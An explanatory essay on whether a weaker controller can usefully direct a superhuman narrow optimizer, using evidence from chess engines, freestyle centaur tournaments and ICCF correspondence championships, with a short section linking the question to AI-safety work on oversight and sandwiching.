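# Overseeing a superhuman narrow optimizer through a weaker general controller

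## What does it mean to direct a system that is better than you?

A narrow optimizer is a system that searches for the best option in one domain by a fixed measure. A chess engine, for example, searches chess moves and scores the resulting positions, and route planners work in a similar way. The controller is the person or general AI system that gives the optimizer its task and decides what to do with its output. The controller is often far worse at the task than the optimizer, as when an amateur runs a chess engine or a language model calls a specialised solver.

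Supervisors can usually check work because they know roughly how to do it themselves. A controller that could not have produced the answer, and may not recognise a good one, needs another way to check it.

### How an engine picks a move

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon divided computer chess into two problems, search and evaluation. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) treats this division as the founding step of the field. A chess engine lists the legal moves in the current position, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth, counted in plies (one ply is one move by one player). It scores the position at the end of each line, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and passes the scores back up the tree. It assumes the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the engine's side and that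 its own side will choose the best.

Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions worth +300 and −100 centipawns to White. After the second, Black can choose between +20 and +50. Black will choose the position that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −100 and the second is worth +20. The engine therefore plays the second.

With about thirty legal moves in a typical position, a six-ply search covers some 729 million lines. Engines therefore drop a branch as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move they have already examined. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, at best lets them search about twice as deep with the same computation. Engines also differ in how they score positions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Stockfish, which then used scoring rules written by human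 experts, with Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose neural network learned from games against itself. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network too.

Every search stops at some depth, and the score at that point is usually an estimate. The score can leave out consequences that lie beyond that depth, a problem the computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. For example, a program searching six plies ahead may find that it loses its queen on the sixth. If giving up a rook first would delay that loss to the eighth ply, the six-ply search includes only the loss of the rook. The program therefore gives up the rook, and then it loses the queen too. Modern engines reduce the problem by searching further where captures or checks are still pending, but they can still miss consequences beyond the point where they stop.

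Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) note in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* that even the best engines cannot determine the optimal move in the large majority of positions. The exceptions are endgames with very few pieces and positions where the search can reach a forced mate or draw. An engine can therefore be far stronger than its controller and still be wrong, so the controller has something to add, at least in principle.

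### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number that predicts results from the difference between two players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus one's own. Equal players expect 0.5 points a game. A player 200 points weaker than the opponent expects about 0.24. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two sides' expected scores by ten.

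If a decent club player rated 1800 plays an engine rated 3155, D is 1355, D/400 is about 3.39, and 10 to that power is about 2,440. The player can expect to score about one point in 2,400 games, through either a single win or two draws. A rating of 3155 is not unusually high for an engine. Stockfish has a setting that holds its play to a chosen Elo level, up to 3190. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating with engines, puts that level above the world champion.

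The figure of 2,400 is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Weaker players tend to do better in practice than Elo's model predicts, and a gap of 1355 points is far outside the range in which people normally test the formula. Ratings also have meaning only within the pool of players who produced them, and engines now get theirs mostly from games against other engines. The February 2026 list from the engine-testing group *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612, while the highest rating any human has reached on the international federation's list is 2882. The difference is 730 points, but Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, argues in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that engine-against-engine tests overstate differences on the human scale.

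Chess engines are stronger than the best human players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates their overtaking of humans to 2006, when a Swedish rating list had the engine Rybka at 2902 and the top human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match nine years earlier, but one match does not establish a higher rating.

### Four jobs and three tests

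A controller directing a stronger optimizer has four jobs. It sets the goal, which in chess includes choosing the position to analyse and how long to search. It chooses among outputs, since an engine can list several moves with a score for each. It checks the outputs using its own analysis, a second engine, or a certificate (extra output that lets a weaker party confirm an answer without repeating the search). It can also override the optimizer by replacing its recommendation with another option. A controller that accepts the recommendation defers to the optimizer, whether or not it has checked anything.

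Choosing moves and setting the goal require different knowledge. An 1800-rated player who overrides a 3155-rated engine because another move looks stronger will usually be wrong. The same player may still be competent to set the goal. For example, the player knows when a draw in the last round is enough to win the tournament, which the engine's score does not reflect.

The score is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the controller wants, and it can be a poor stand-in even when it is accurate. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, notes that two positions with similar scores can differ greatly in how hard they are for a person to play. In one, the best line consists of forced moves that almost anyone would find, while in the other, each step offers several plausible moves and only near-perfect play keeps the advantage. Barthelemy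 measured this difference as entropy, low for forced lines and high for open ones, and found that most players below expert level struggle with high-entropy lines, especially where the score is within one pawn of equality. About two thirds of positions are that close. A player who takes the top-scoring move and plans to continue without the engine may therefore be choosing a position that only the engine could handle.

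Whether a controller does its jobs well depends on what one counts as success, and there are three tests worth keeping apart.

Directing the optimizer gives *better results* if the controller and optimizer together outperform the optimizer alone, by the optimizer's own measure. The comparison has to be with the optimizer because an 1800-rated chess player who copies every engine move gains more than a thousand points of playing strength while contributing nothing. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who mapped 84 chess studies published from 2023 to 2026, stress that improved human performance does not establish synergy, which means a team result better than its best member would get alone.

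*Errors caught* measures whether the controller notices when the optimizer is wrong. A controller can catch real errors without improving the average result if it also replaces enough good moves with bad ones.

*Goal kept* asks whether the outcome serves what the controller wanted in the first place.

A chess teacher can make an engine's results worse and still achieve the teacher's own goal. Suppose the teacher wants to give a pupil rated 1500 an instructive game. At full strength the engine wins every time, so the teacher sets Stockfish to 1500. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* describes how, at reduced settings, the engine applies a random bias to the scores of slightly weaker moves, which makes it more likely to play them. Its play becomes much worse by its own measure, but the pupil gets a real contest, which was the purpose. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that chess platforms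 began to offer weakened engines because engines became less fun and less instructive to play against as they improved.

The verdict changes if the teacher wanted the pupil to practise against the sort of moves human opponents make, because a weakened engine may not provide them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested how well fifteen versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit on search depth, predicted the moves of human players. The stronger versions predicted better at almost every level of human skill, so cutting the search depth had made the engine easier to beat without making it play like a weaker person. To get human-like moves, the researchers built a different system, Maia, and trained nine versions of it, each on human games from a different rating band. Each version predicted best near its own band. The teacher would have needed a different tool, and could not have discovered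 the mistake from the pupil's wins and losses.

### Where the question arises in AI safety

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task, rather than the single agent with its own goals that much early writing pictured. Broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones, much as a company coordinates its specialists, and some services could be far better than any human at what they do. Drexler separates three ways for people to stay involved in AI research. They can participate in the process, which may slow it down; guide it by setting objectives and assessing results; or monitor it so that they can intervene. People can guide and monitor the research without keeping pace with each step, just as they can give an engine a position without following its search.

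Drexler also argues that people can benefit from better judgement without handing over high-level decisions. A system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options, and people can choose among them. This seems right, but much depends on which options are offered. Chess engines often find two or three moves of nearly equal value, and a weak player's choice among those makes little difference. When the options differ in ways the controller cannot judge, the choice rests on the assessments that come with them. Drexler accepts that the safeguard against a plan that meets the request in some perverse way is the quality of the options and of their assessment. He adds that systems which give people what they think they want can still do great harm. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the services model fitted reality quite well, even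 though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, approached the problem through general models. She calls a model narrowly superhuman if it is better at a task than some salient group of people, such as crowd workers or the users of a forum, which is not what the term would mean for a chess engine. Her example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had been trained on enough medical text to perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, its answers were closer to what a random internet user would write. She asked how to draw out the full ability of such a model when its trainers can neither demonstrate the best answer nor reliably recognise it.

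One way to study this is sandwiching. Researchers pick a model whose ability lies between that of two groups, such as lay people and doctors, and look for methods that help the weaker group reach the stronger group's judgements. They use the experts only to check whether the method worked, not to train the model. A commenter on the post that proposed sandwiching compared the task to that of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but knows little law, and so must rely on a lawyer who doesn't know the owner's aim. The commenter doubted that centuries of practice had produced a good solution.

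Cotra considered AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, a less interesting case. It was superhuman in a much stronger sense, since it probably made moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. But winning and losing gave it an exact training signal, and health advice has no equivalent. Chess engines belong in the same category as AlphaGo Zero. They can show whether a weaker party can choose, check and override when the optimizer really is working on the stated goal. They reveal much less about whether a general model is giving its best answer.

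### What chess can and cannot stand in for

Within that limit, chess is an unusually good domain to study. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give three reasons for using it as a model system: machines play far better than the best humans, an accurate rating scale covers players from beginners to world champions, and the records are enormous, with over a billion games played online in 2019 alone. People have also played competitive games with help from engines since 1998, so there is a direct record of controllers at work.

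In chess, researchers can also use a stronger engine to grade each move afterwards. Strittmatter and colleagues did this for more than 100,000 moves from around 2,000 professional games played between 2014 and 2017. They compared each player's choices with those of an engine limited to roughly human strength, and used a much stronger engine to evaluate both. Professionals departed from the limited engine's choices more often when they moved quickly, and these faster decisions were associated with better performance. This suggests that human intuition contains something that search of equal strength lacks. It does not show that intuition improves on an engine a thousand rating points stronger, which is harder to show and is what matters for a controller.

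Checking a system's work is easier in chess than almost anywhere else. The rules fix the possible moves, the game ends in a result that both sides accept, and the engine's score does not depend on whether the player believes it. An engineer who directs a design optimizer, by contrast, has to write the measure of success, may leave something out, and might learn of the omission only years later. But a weaker controller also has less to contribute in chess, because its most plausible contribution is knowledge of what somebody wants, and in a tournament game everyone already knows that. If controllers add nothing to an engine's play, that is therefore weaker evidence against controllers in other fields than it first appears.

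## Did people with chess engines beat engines alone?

People with chess engines probably beat engines alone until some time between 2008 and 2014. A firmer answer is hard to give because few experiments have had one engine on one computer play many games with a person in charge and many without. Most of the evidence comes from a mathematician's own tests, a series of prize tournaments and some later computer grading of the moves.

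### Choosing between two programs

In 1984 the Scottish International Master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, then the computer world champion, by keeping the positions closed and waiting. With nothing to calculate, the program made aimless moves until it had weakened its own position, and Levy won easily. Ingo Althöfer, a mathematics student in West Germany, wondered whether the program would have done better if somebody had given it a plan at those moments.

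*The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes a way to combine a human coordinator with two different chess computers. (Dreihirn, or 3-Hirn, means "triple brain".) Each computer analyses the position and proposes a move. The coordinator must play one of the proposed moves, and so has a choice only when the computers disagree. The coordinator also decides how long the computers search. Althöfer eventually wanted a program to do the choosing, but he could not yet say what criteria it should use.

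Althöfer's first tournament used two mid-range machines, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, each rated about 1500. Eight club players faced the team twice each, and the best scorers then played two more games. The team won 7 of the 20 games and lost 13. One of his opponents that year was rated about 1850. If that was typical of the eight, a 35% score means the team played at roughly 1740. That is much stronger than either machine, but Althöfer's own rating was between 1900 and 2000, so he would probably have done better playing alone.

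In the last game of the tournament, the team was two pawns up and could have won at once with a rook move, but neither computer proposed it, so Althöfer could not play it. Three moves later he had a choice between a move that left the position unclear and one that lost to a queen sacrifice. He overlooked the sacrifice, chose that move and resigned soon afterwards.

Over the next decade the programs improved but Althöfer did not, so the later experiments are more relevant to a weak controller. By the mid-1990s his best program was rated above 2400, at least 400 points higher than he was. *Intelligent Game Play by Robots* (Althöfer, 2015) reports a gain of 200 rating points from adding a coordinator, across a wide range of programs and opponents between 1985 and 1997. An abstract by Althöfer (2000) states that an amateur improved much stronger programs "by more than a class" (a class is a band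 of 200 points).

Some of that gain might have come from combining two programs, regardless of who chose between their moves. Programs of equal strength proposed different moves in about 40% of positions, so there was often a choice to make. In 1988 Althöfer tested whether mixing alone helped by flipping a coin to choose between two programs' moves. The coin-flipping team scored 8–8 against one of the programs and 8.5–7.5 against the other. Thirty-two games are too few to rule out a small benefit from mixing, but a 200-point rating gain would have produced a score of about 24 out of 32, and the team scored 16.5. So the person's choices seem to have mattered.

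The human coordinator mostly added continuity. In quiet positions the programs' proposals followed no long-term plan, and the coordinator could pick out the ones that fitted together. Althöfer gives an example from a 1994 tournament, where his team reached a very bad position against the program Schach 3.0. He began with two modest pawn moves and steered towards counterplay that he thought most chess computers would have missed. His opponent then retreated a knight to the wrong square, and he judged that any average program could have won the game for him from there.

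The 200 points rest on Althöfer's work alone. He invented the method, coordinated the play and reported the results, over about 130 games with a changing set of programs. His best-known successes were also against people. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* lists a 1997 report of a victory over the grandmaster Gennadi Timoshchenko. Althöfer (1998) reported a 5–3 win over the grandmaster Artur Yusupov from shuffled starting positions, using two programs that each listed several moves instead of one. Those programs might have beaten Yusupov without Althöfer, whose own rating never reached 2000.

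### From León to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov brought the idea to top-level chess in June 1998, when he played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour on the clock and could use an engine, Fritz 5, however he liked, with the final say on every move. The match ended 3–3. Viswanathan Anand won the next three León events and lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Because both players always had engines, the León events show how grandmasters use them, but not whether a grandmaster with an engine beats an engine alone.

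Freestyle chess tested this, because anyone could enter with any kind of help. Althöfer and his student Timo Klaustermeyer introduced it in 2004. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* backed eight PAL/CSS tournaments on the Playchess server. Grandmasters entered with engines and colleagues, amateurs entered with home computers, and some people let an engine play by itself.

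Two amateurs won the first freestyle chess tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies team ZackS as Steven Cramton, with a US rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen, with 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. They entered through the qualifier for untitled players, and in the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated over 2600 by 2.5–1.5. Two entries from Hydra, a chess computer with special-purpose hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals.

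Hydra also lost to Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, who won two games and drew a third in a match that lasted many months. Nickel's rating in ordinary chess never went above 2128. Correspondence players have days for each move and commonly consult engines, so this result also counts as a win for a person working with an engine.

Writing in 2010 about ZackS's victory, Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that such a team was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

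One tournament is too little evidence for so strong a conclusion. The final lasted only four games. If two sides are exactly equal and draw 60% of their games, each has about a one-in-three chance of winning such a match by at least a point. Nobody measured the process either, so ZackS may have won through a better method of consulting engines, better-prepared openings, or luck.

Later tournaments show how much teams' results varied. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that ZackS scored 4 points out of 8 in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament and finished 54th of 112. Anson Williams of England came 83rd, but won the seventh tournament a few months later. A poor result over eight rounds is therefore weak evidence of a team's strength, and presumably a good one is too.

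That qualifier also allows a direct comparison with unattended engines. Sujay Jagannathan let the engine Rybka play by itself on 32 processors and finished first, scoring 6.5 out of 8 without a loss. About half the field let their engines play alone, as did five of the ten qualifiers, so at this stage centaurs were no more likely to advance than engines alone. None of the grandmasters qualified, although three International Masters did, which fits Kasparov's view that chess strength was not enough.

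Jagannathan's record complicates the rest of the claim. He had entered the previous final with similarly powerful hardware and finished second last, after software bugs and lost connections ruined the first day. He credited his recovery to a better opening book (the stored moves an engine plays before it starts to calculate), fewer bugs and some luck. The better book and fewer bugs were also improvements in process, made before the games began, so an engine playing "alone" still depended on the person who had set it up.

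Vasik Rajlich, an International Master and the author of Rybka, won the sixth tournament after finishing eighth in the qualifier. Nickel later wrote that centaurs did better in finals, where everyone played everyone, than in large open events with pairings at short notice, because in finals they had time to prepare for each opponent.

ZackS's victory proves that two players of modest strength could win such an event. Showing that their method was better than a strong engine, or than a grandmaster's method, would have taken many more games on equal hardware.

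### Grading the moves

Grading individual moves gives much more information about the same tournaments than counting results, because each game has one result but dozens of moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, graded the moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He used Stockfish 4, released that August, to search every position to a depth of 19.

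Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years. A performance was one entrant's moves in one event, or in ten games of a longer engine match, and had to contain at least 100 moves. He ranked the performances mainly by how often the entrant chose the same move as Stockfish 4 and by how much value the entrant lost per move when Stockfish 4 preferred something else.

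The two groups were the same size, so freestyle should have taken about 50 of the top 100 places if the groups were equally good. It took 85, including 8 of the top 10, when ranked by agreement with Stockfish 4, but slightly less than half when ranked by average error.

Agreement with the judge and average loss can easily rank players differently, because an agreement score counts a harmless alternative the same as a blunder. Suppose one player agrees with the judge on 70% of moves and loses 0.30 pawns on each of the others, for an average loss of 0.09 pawns a move. A second player agrees on only 60% but loses 0.05 pawns on each of the others, for an average of 0.02. The second player ranks lower on agreement despite making much smaller errors.

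Agreement also depends on the position. When only one move avoids disaster, any competent player finds it and matches the judge. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) measured this effect by using a statistical model of a player rated 3050 to estimate how often that player would pick the judge's first choice in different sets of games. Since the modelled player stays the same, any difference between the sets comes from the positions. They also estimated from the moves how strongly each group had played, this time with Rybka 3 as the judge.

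| Games | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, up to move 60 | Expected agreement for a 3050 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 | 59.5% |
| Three freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 | 65.0% |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 | 57.1% |

The same player would agree with the judge 5.5 percentage points more often in the freestyle games than in the engine games of the same years. A good part of freestyle's higher agreement rate may therefore reflect the positions its players steered into. Regan and his co-authors concluded that people brought the games to a crisis earlier than engines did on their own, so human control changed the play, whether or not it improved it.

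The judge is also a problem. Regan's earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had relied on older Rybkas, so their moves may have agreed with the judge's partly because the engines were related. Switching to Stockfish 4 mostly fixed this, since only Stockfish's ancestor, Glaurung, existed in the freestyle years. But the judge rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players. In the 2014 paper, the depth setting for a slightly later Stockfish corresponds to a playing strength of roughly 2700. A judge at that level will sometimes count a better move as a mistake.

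Average error is also biased, probably against freestyle, because the eng
-only performances with the lowest average error had more time per move. They came from matches run by the testing group CEGT, which allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, or three minutes a move. The freestyle time limits allowed between one and two minutes a move in a 60-move game.

The estimated ratings in the table are the best evidence that centaurs were once ahead. Over all moves, centaurs led by 121 points in 2007–08, enough for an expected score of about 67%. However, engines playing alone tended to prolong games, and long endings lowered their estimated rating. Excluding moves after move 60, the gap is 56 points, or an expected score of 58%. Chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that large, though it is less than three standard errors, a cautious threshold.

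Hardware could explain some of the remaining lead. CEGT gave each engine a single processor core, while a good freestyle machine of the period had four. The comparison is also between the best freestyle teams, those that had reached a final, and seven of the strongest engines. Centaurs probably led in 2007–08, but it is unclear how much of their lead came from human judgement.

By 2013, people with engines had lost their lead over engines alone, at least as measured by estimated ratings. The engines in a leading computer tournament that year had an estimated rating of 3083, within the margin of error of the estimate for the freestyle finals five years earlier.

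### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

New freestyle teams also had better engines, so the 2013 figure doesn't show whether people could still improve on them. The best test came in February 2014, when the InfinityChess server began a tournament for 30 invited players, with prizes worth $20,000. Each game allowed 90 minutes a side plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, the players chose whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine mostly did, and only two let an engine play every round.

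*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had played 96 games against unattended engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. They scored 53.5 points, or 55.7%, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points.

If the games are treated as independent, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from roughly 50% to 62%. The true rating lead could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 85 points.

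The draw for colours also favoured the centaurs, who had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Weighting both colours equally lowers their overall score to 54.4%, an advantage of about 31 Elo points, and puts an even result further inside the range.

The lead was uneven across opponents as well:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
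|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, various versions | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually strong computers. The centaurs scored 58% against everything else. Thirty games are too few to tell 50% from 58%, so these results don't establish that people stopped adding anything once the engine had good enough hardware, though that may be true.

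Nickel, who directed the tournament, also gave reasons for the results. He said centaurs were more flexible and better at choosing a promising strategy, often from the opening on. They could compare analyses from different engines when these conflicted. If they knew which engine they were facing, they could aim for positions it was thought to handle badly. Some ran several computers at once or divided the analysis among helpers, although coordinating the helpers took time.

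Much of the centaurs' handicap came from the clock. A centaur had to operate the engines, read their output and enter the moves by hand. An unattended engine played its opening book instantly, gaining 15 seconds with each move. It then kept calculating while its opponent was thinking, and could answer at once if the expected reply came. People also made operating mistakes and misread the engines' output. An engine left uninterrupted sometimes found a key move that a centaur had underestimated or overlooked.

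Several of the centaurs' advantages required little chess judgement during the game. A program can compare engines, and anyone with money can add computers. Nickel thought the centaurs' edge came mainly from exploiting opening advantages. The results are consistent with this, since 20 of their 24 wins came with White and their edge almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. This suggests that the useful human work was largely choosing which positions the engines would play, and much of that can be done before the game. Replacing the engine's preferred move with a better one may have contributed rather little.

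Draws were reducing whatever edge was left. About 61% of games between centaurs and engines ended in a draw, as did 72.5% of those between two centaurs. Nickel attributed the draws to better technology. Standard four-core computers now correctly played many positions, especially endgames, that slower machines had got wrong when short of time, so players with better equipment or analysis had fewer mistakes to exploit.

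### When the evidence of a lead runs out

Williams was leading the Freestyle Battle at the time of Nickel's report, on tie-break from Alvin Alcala of the Philippines. Most of the field were centaurs, so the leaders' places are weak evidence of how centaurs compare with engines alone. Move quality is better evidence. In their preliminary analysis of the same tournament, Regan and colleagues found that people still made the games more forcing. They did not find that overall quality was higher than that of current engines playing alone, although they had found this in the PAL/CSS finals.

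InfinityChess later held weekend events for centaurs, a team cup and, in 2017, a $20,000 tournament called the Ultimate Challenge. An engine entered as Zor won it. The highest-placed centaur, a German player using the name Thomas A. Anderson, came third. He had placed fifth in the 2014 standings under his real name, Roland del Rio.

One win for an engine does not prove that engines had become better than centaurs, by the same standard that applies to ZackS. But it means the last direct evidence of a centaur lead dates from March 2014, and that lead was small enough to be chance. The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for work alongside machines in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, but he was among those who already found a major advantage hard to see that year. Kasparov still said in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best computers.

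## What do players add now that engines are far stronger?

The longest record of people playing with engines comes from correspondence chess, where a game can last for years. Its players have far more time and computing power for each move than freestyle teams had, and the best of them now draw almost every game. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the players contribute, though some of the games are better evidence.

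### How a correspondence game works

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs a world championship with several qualifying stages. The final normally has 17 players, and each plays all 16 others at once on the federation's server. The ICCF (2026) rules give each player 50 days for every ten moves. Unused days carry over, but after 20 days on one move, each further day counts double. Players must decide their own moves. They may consult engines, books and databases first, but not another person, except a teammate in a team event.

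In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, lists the tools that players now have. In the opening, they look up positions in databases of millions of games and in an online database of engine scores for opening moves. In the middlegame, they search for older games with a similar pawn structure. For endings, they have tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. For everything else, they rely on engines, mainly Stockfish and Leela.

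*USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes how Edwards used these tools. He had a month before play began to study his opponents' earlier games and look for weak openings. During play he ran engines on two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and in his hardest game he gave them five days or more for every move. He advises anyone who wants to compete at this level to retire first. He tested candidate moves by following each one several moves further, starting a new search from there and seeing whether the score changed, rather than simply copying the engine's top move. A new search can change the score because the engine concentrates on that one line instead of dividing its search among many.

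### Where the wins went

Decisive games used to be common. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in 1968 with twelve more wins than losses. Strong engines were already available when the 24th final began in 2009, yet the table in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* still shows 35 wins in 136 games, three of them by default against the same player. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, which covers play from 2015 to 2018, shows 13 wins. There have been almost no decisive games since 2020.

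| Final | Played | Games finished | Wins | Wins by default, forfeit or death | Other wins, as a share of the remaining games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 35 | 3 | 24% |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 136 | 13 | 0 | 10% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 17 | 13 | 3% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 34th | since December 2024 | about 57 of 105 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, apparently by forfeit. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that these games stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win was against that player, and the other came when an opponent made a clerical error and entered the wrong move.

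Three other players also finished with two wins and 14 draws, so the title went to a tie-break, which adds the scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with. All four leaders had beaten the player who forfeited. Edwards's other beaten opponent finished on 8 points and the other leaders' finished on 7½, so a clerical error gave him the world championship by 68.25 tie-break points to 68.

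The Spectator counted only one ordinary win in the 120 games that did not involve the forfeiting player. The table printed with Edwards's article contains four, including the clerical error. Without that error there are three, or only one in every 40 games, and it is unclear why the column left out two of them. The win it counted was Sergey Osipov's against Thomas Schwetlick, whose defence Edwards calls suboptimal. Edwards also warns that a player can lose by choosing a favourite but inferior opening, though he adds that most players at this level have given such openings up.

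The 33rd final had no ordinary wins. Aleksandr Dronov, who had won the 29th, died in December 2023 with ten games unfinished, and his opponents in those games received the points. The other 126 games were drawn. The ten players who gained a point from Dronov's death shared the title, an outcome Tani (2025) calls "perhaps paradoxical" in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. If officials had judged those ten games drawn, all 17 players would have finished level. The ICCF has since changed its rules so that a dead player's unfinished games normally go to adjudication.

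The organisers of the 34th final could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part, so they started with 15. By 23 August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, all in draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026). Games that finish early are more likely to be quiet draws, so a few wins may still come. The next final will not start before the second quarter of 2027. Only the top level is short of players, since entries for the preliminary stage rose by 23% in 2026.

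### Moves that the engines missed

Edwards's best examples of a human contribution come from before the 32nd final. In one, he played White against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, who was rated 2594. After 20 moves each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. A 2014 opening book and the engines of the time recommended castling because it led to an ending in which White was a pawn ahead.

The extra pawn was useless because White's bishop moved only on light squares and Black's only on dark squares. Black could block White's pawns on dark squares, where White's bishop could never attack the blockade. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes that ending as a complete draw.

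Edwards instead played 21.Rb5, moving a rook to a square where Black could exchange it. Black took the rook, and White recaptured with a pawn, which became a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn could stop from promoting. By move 32 the queens were also gone, and each side had a rook and five pawns. White was no longer ahead in material, but with rooks on the board, Black could not simply set up a blockade and wait. White's king eventually advanced and captured pawns, and Black resigned on move 77.

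Edwards considered the win far beyond the engines' horizon. That is plausible, since White made 56 moves from the rook move to the resignation, and no engine can search every line that far. Edwards presumably did not calculate that far either, but he knew which of the two endings was a draw and which offered real chances, so he could choose between them.

His 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, shows more clearly how a person can direct an engine. On move 12 Edwards moved a bishop to d3. Engines rejected the move because it appeared to lose a knight four moves later, and Edwards reports that they still rejected it after days of analysis. But once Black had trapped the knight, White could sacrifice the bishop on h7 and win by force. When Edwards started the engines from the position after the sacrifice, they confirmed at high depth that White was winning.

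The sacrifice was only a few moves away, so search depth alone does not explain the engines' failure to find it. Engines spend less effort on moves that look bad early on, and Edwards suspects this is why they never examined the line properly. He had reason to look there, having written a book about that bishop sacrifice. Viswanathan Anand reached the same position soon afterwards and played a different move.

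These are strong examples of a person finding something the engine had missed, and in the Lobanov game the engine could confirm the idea once it had the right position. But Edwards chose both games from his own wins. He does not give the engines' scores or search depths, so nobody can tell from his account how long a current engine would need to find either move. He also places both games in the period before engines adopted neural networks, and writes that everything has changed since.

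Edwards had prepared both moves before the games. That fits the 2014 freestyle results, in which most of the centaurs' advantage seemed to come from the opening.

### A plan that ran out of moves

Edwards's example from the newer period is his game against Osipov in the 32nd final, which lasted 119 moves. Edwards chose a rare opening that Osipov had handled inaccurately before. It led to a position with the pawns largely locked together, so White could rearrange pieces for a long time.

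From about move 21, the engine gave more than ten different moves the same score, even after days of searching. Edwards could tell from the scores that none of these moves was a mistake, but not which of them would lead to progress.

Edwards came up with a plan that the engine did not find. He wanted to provoke Black into advancing the pawns on the left side of the board until the b-pawn reached b3. With that side closed, White's king would be safe there, and White could double the rooks on the g-file and break through on the right. The engine helped him work out the best square for each piece.

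The first step worked by move 29. The second took until move 71, when Black's b-pawn advanced to b5. By then each side had made 37 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Under the fifty-move rule, the game is a draw after 50 such moves by each side. Edwards believed he could force the pawn on to b4, but only by exceeding that limit, so he opened the position another way. He kept some advantage for a while, but the game ended in a draw.

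Edwards presents this as planning that the engine could neither produce nor assess. But if the win needed more than 50 quiet moves, the position was a draw under the rules, and an engine that scored it as level was right. No one tested the final breakthrough either, because Black's pawn never reached b3.

Still, Edwards was trying to do something the score did not measure. A dozen moves can all keep the draw while setting the opponent very different problems. Choosing well among them could win many games against a person without an engine. But Osipov had engines and could take days over each move, and Edwards credits him with an amazing defence of his own. The Spectator estimated that Edwards spent thousands of hours working to win one game in the final.

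### Planning or copying?

Edwards argues that the best players still do not let their computers choose their moves. He considers engines superb at calculation but weaker at long-term planning in fixed pawn structures, especially between the opening and the middlegame. As White, he tries to keep many pieces on the board and avoid forced sequences, because these give an opponent's engine a path to equality that it can verify.

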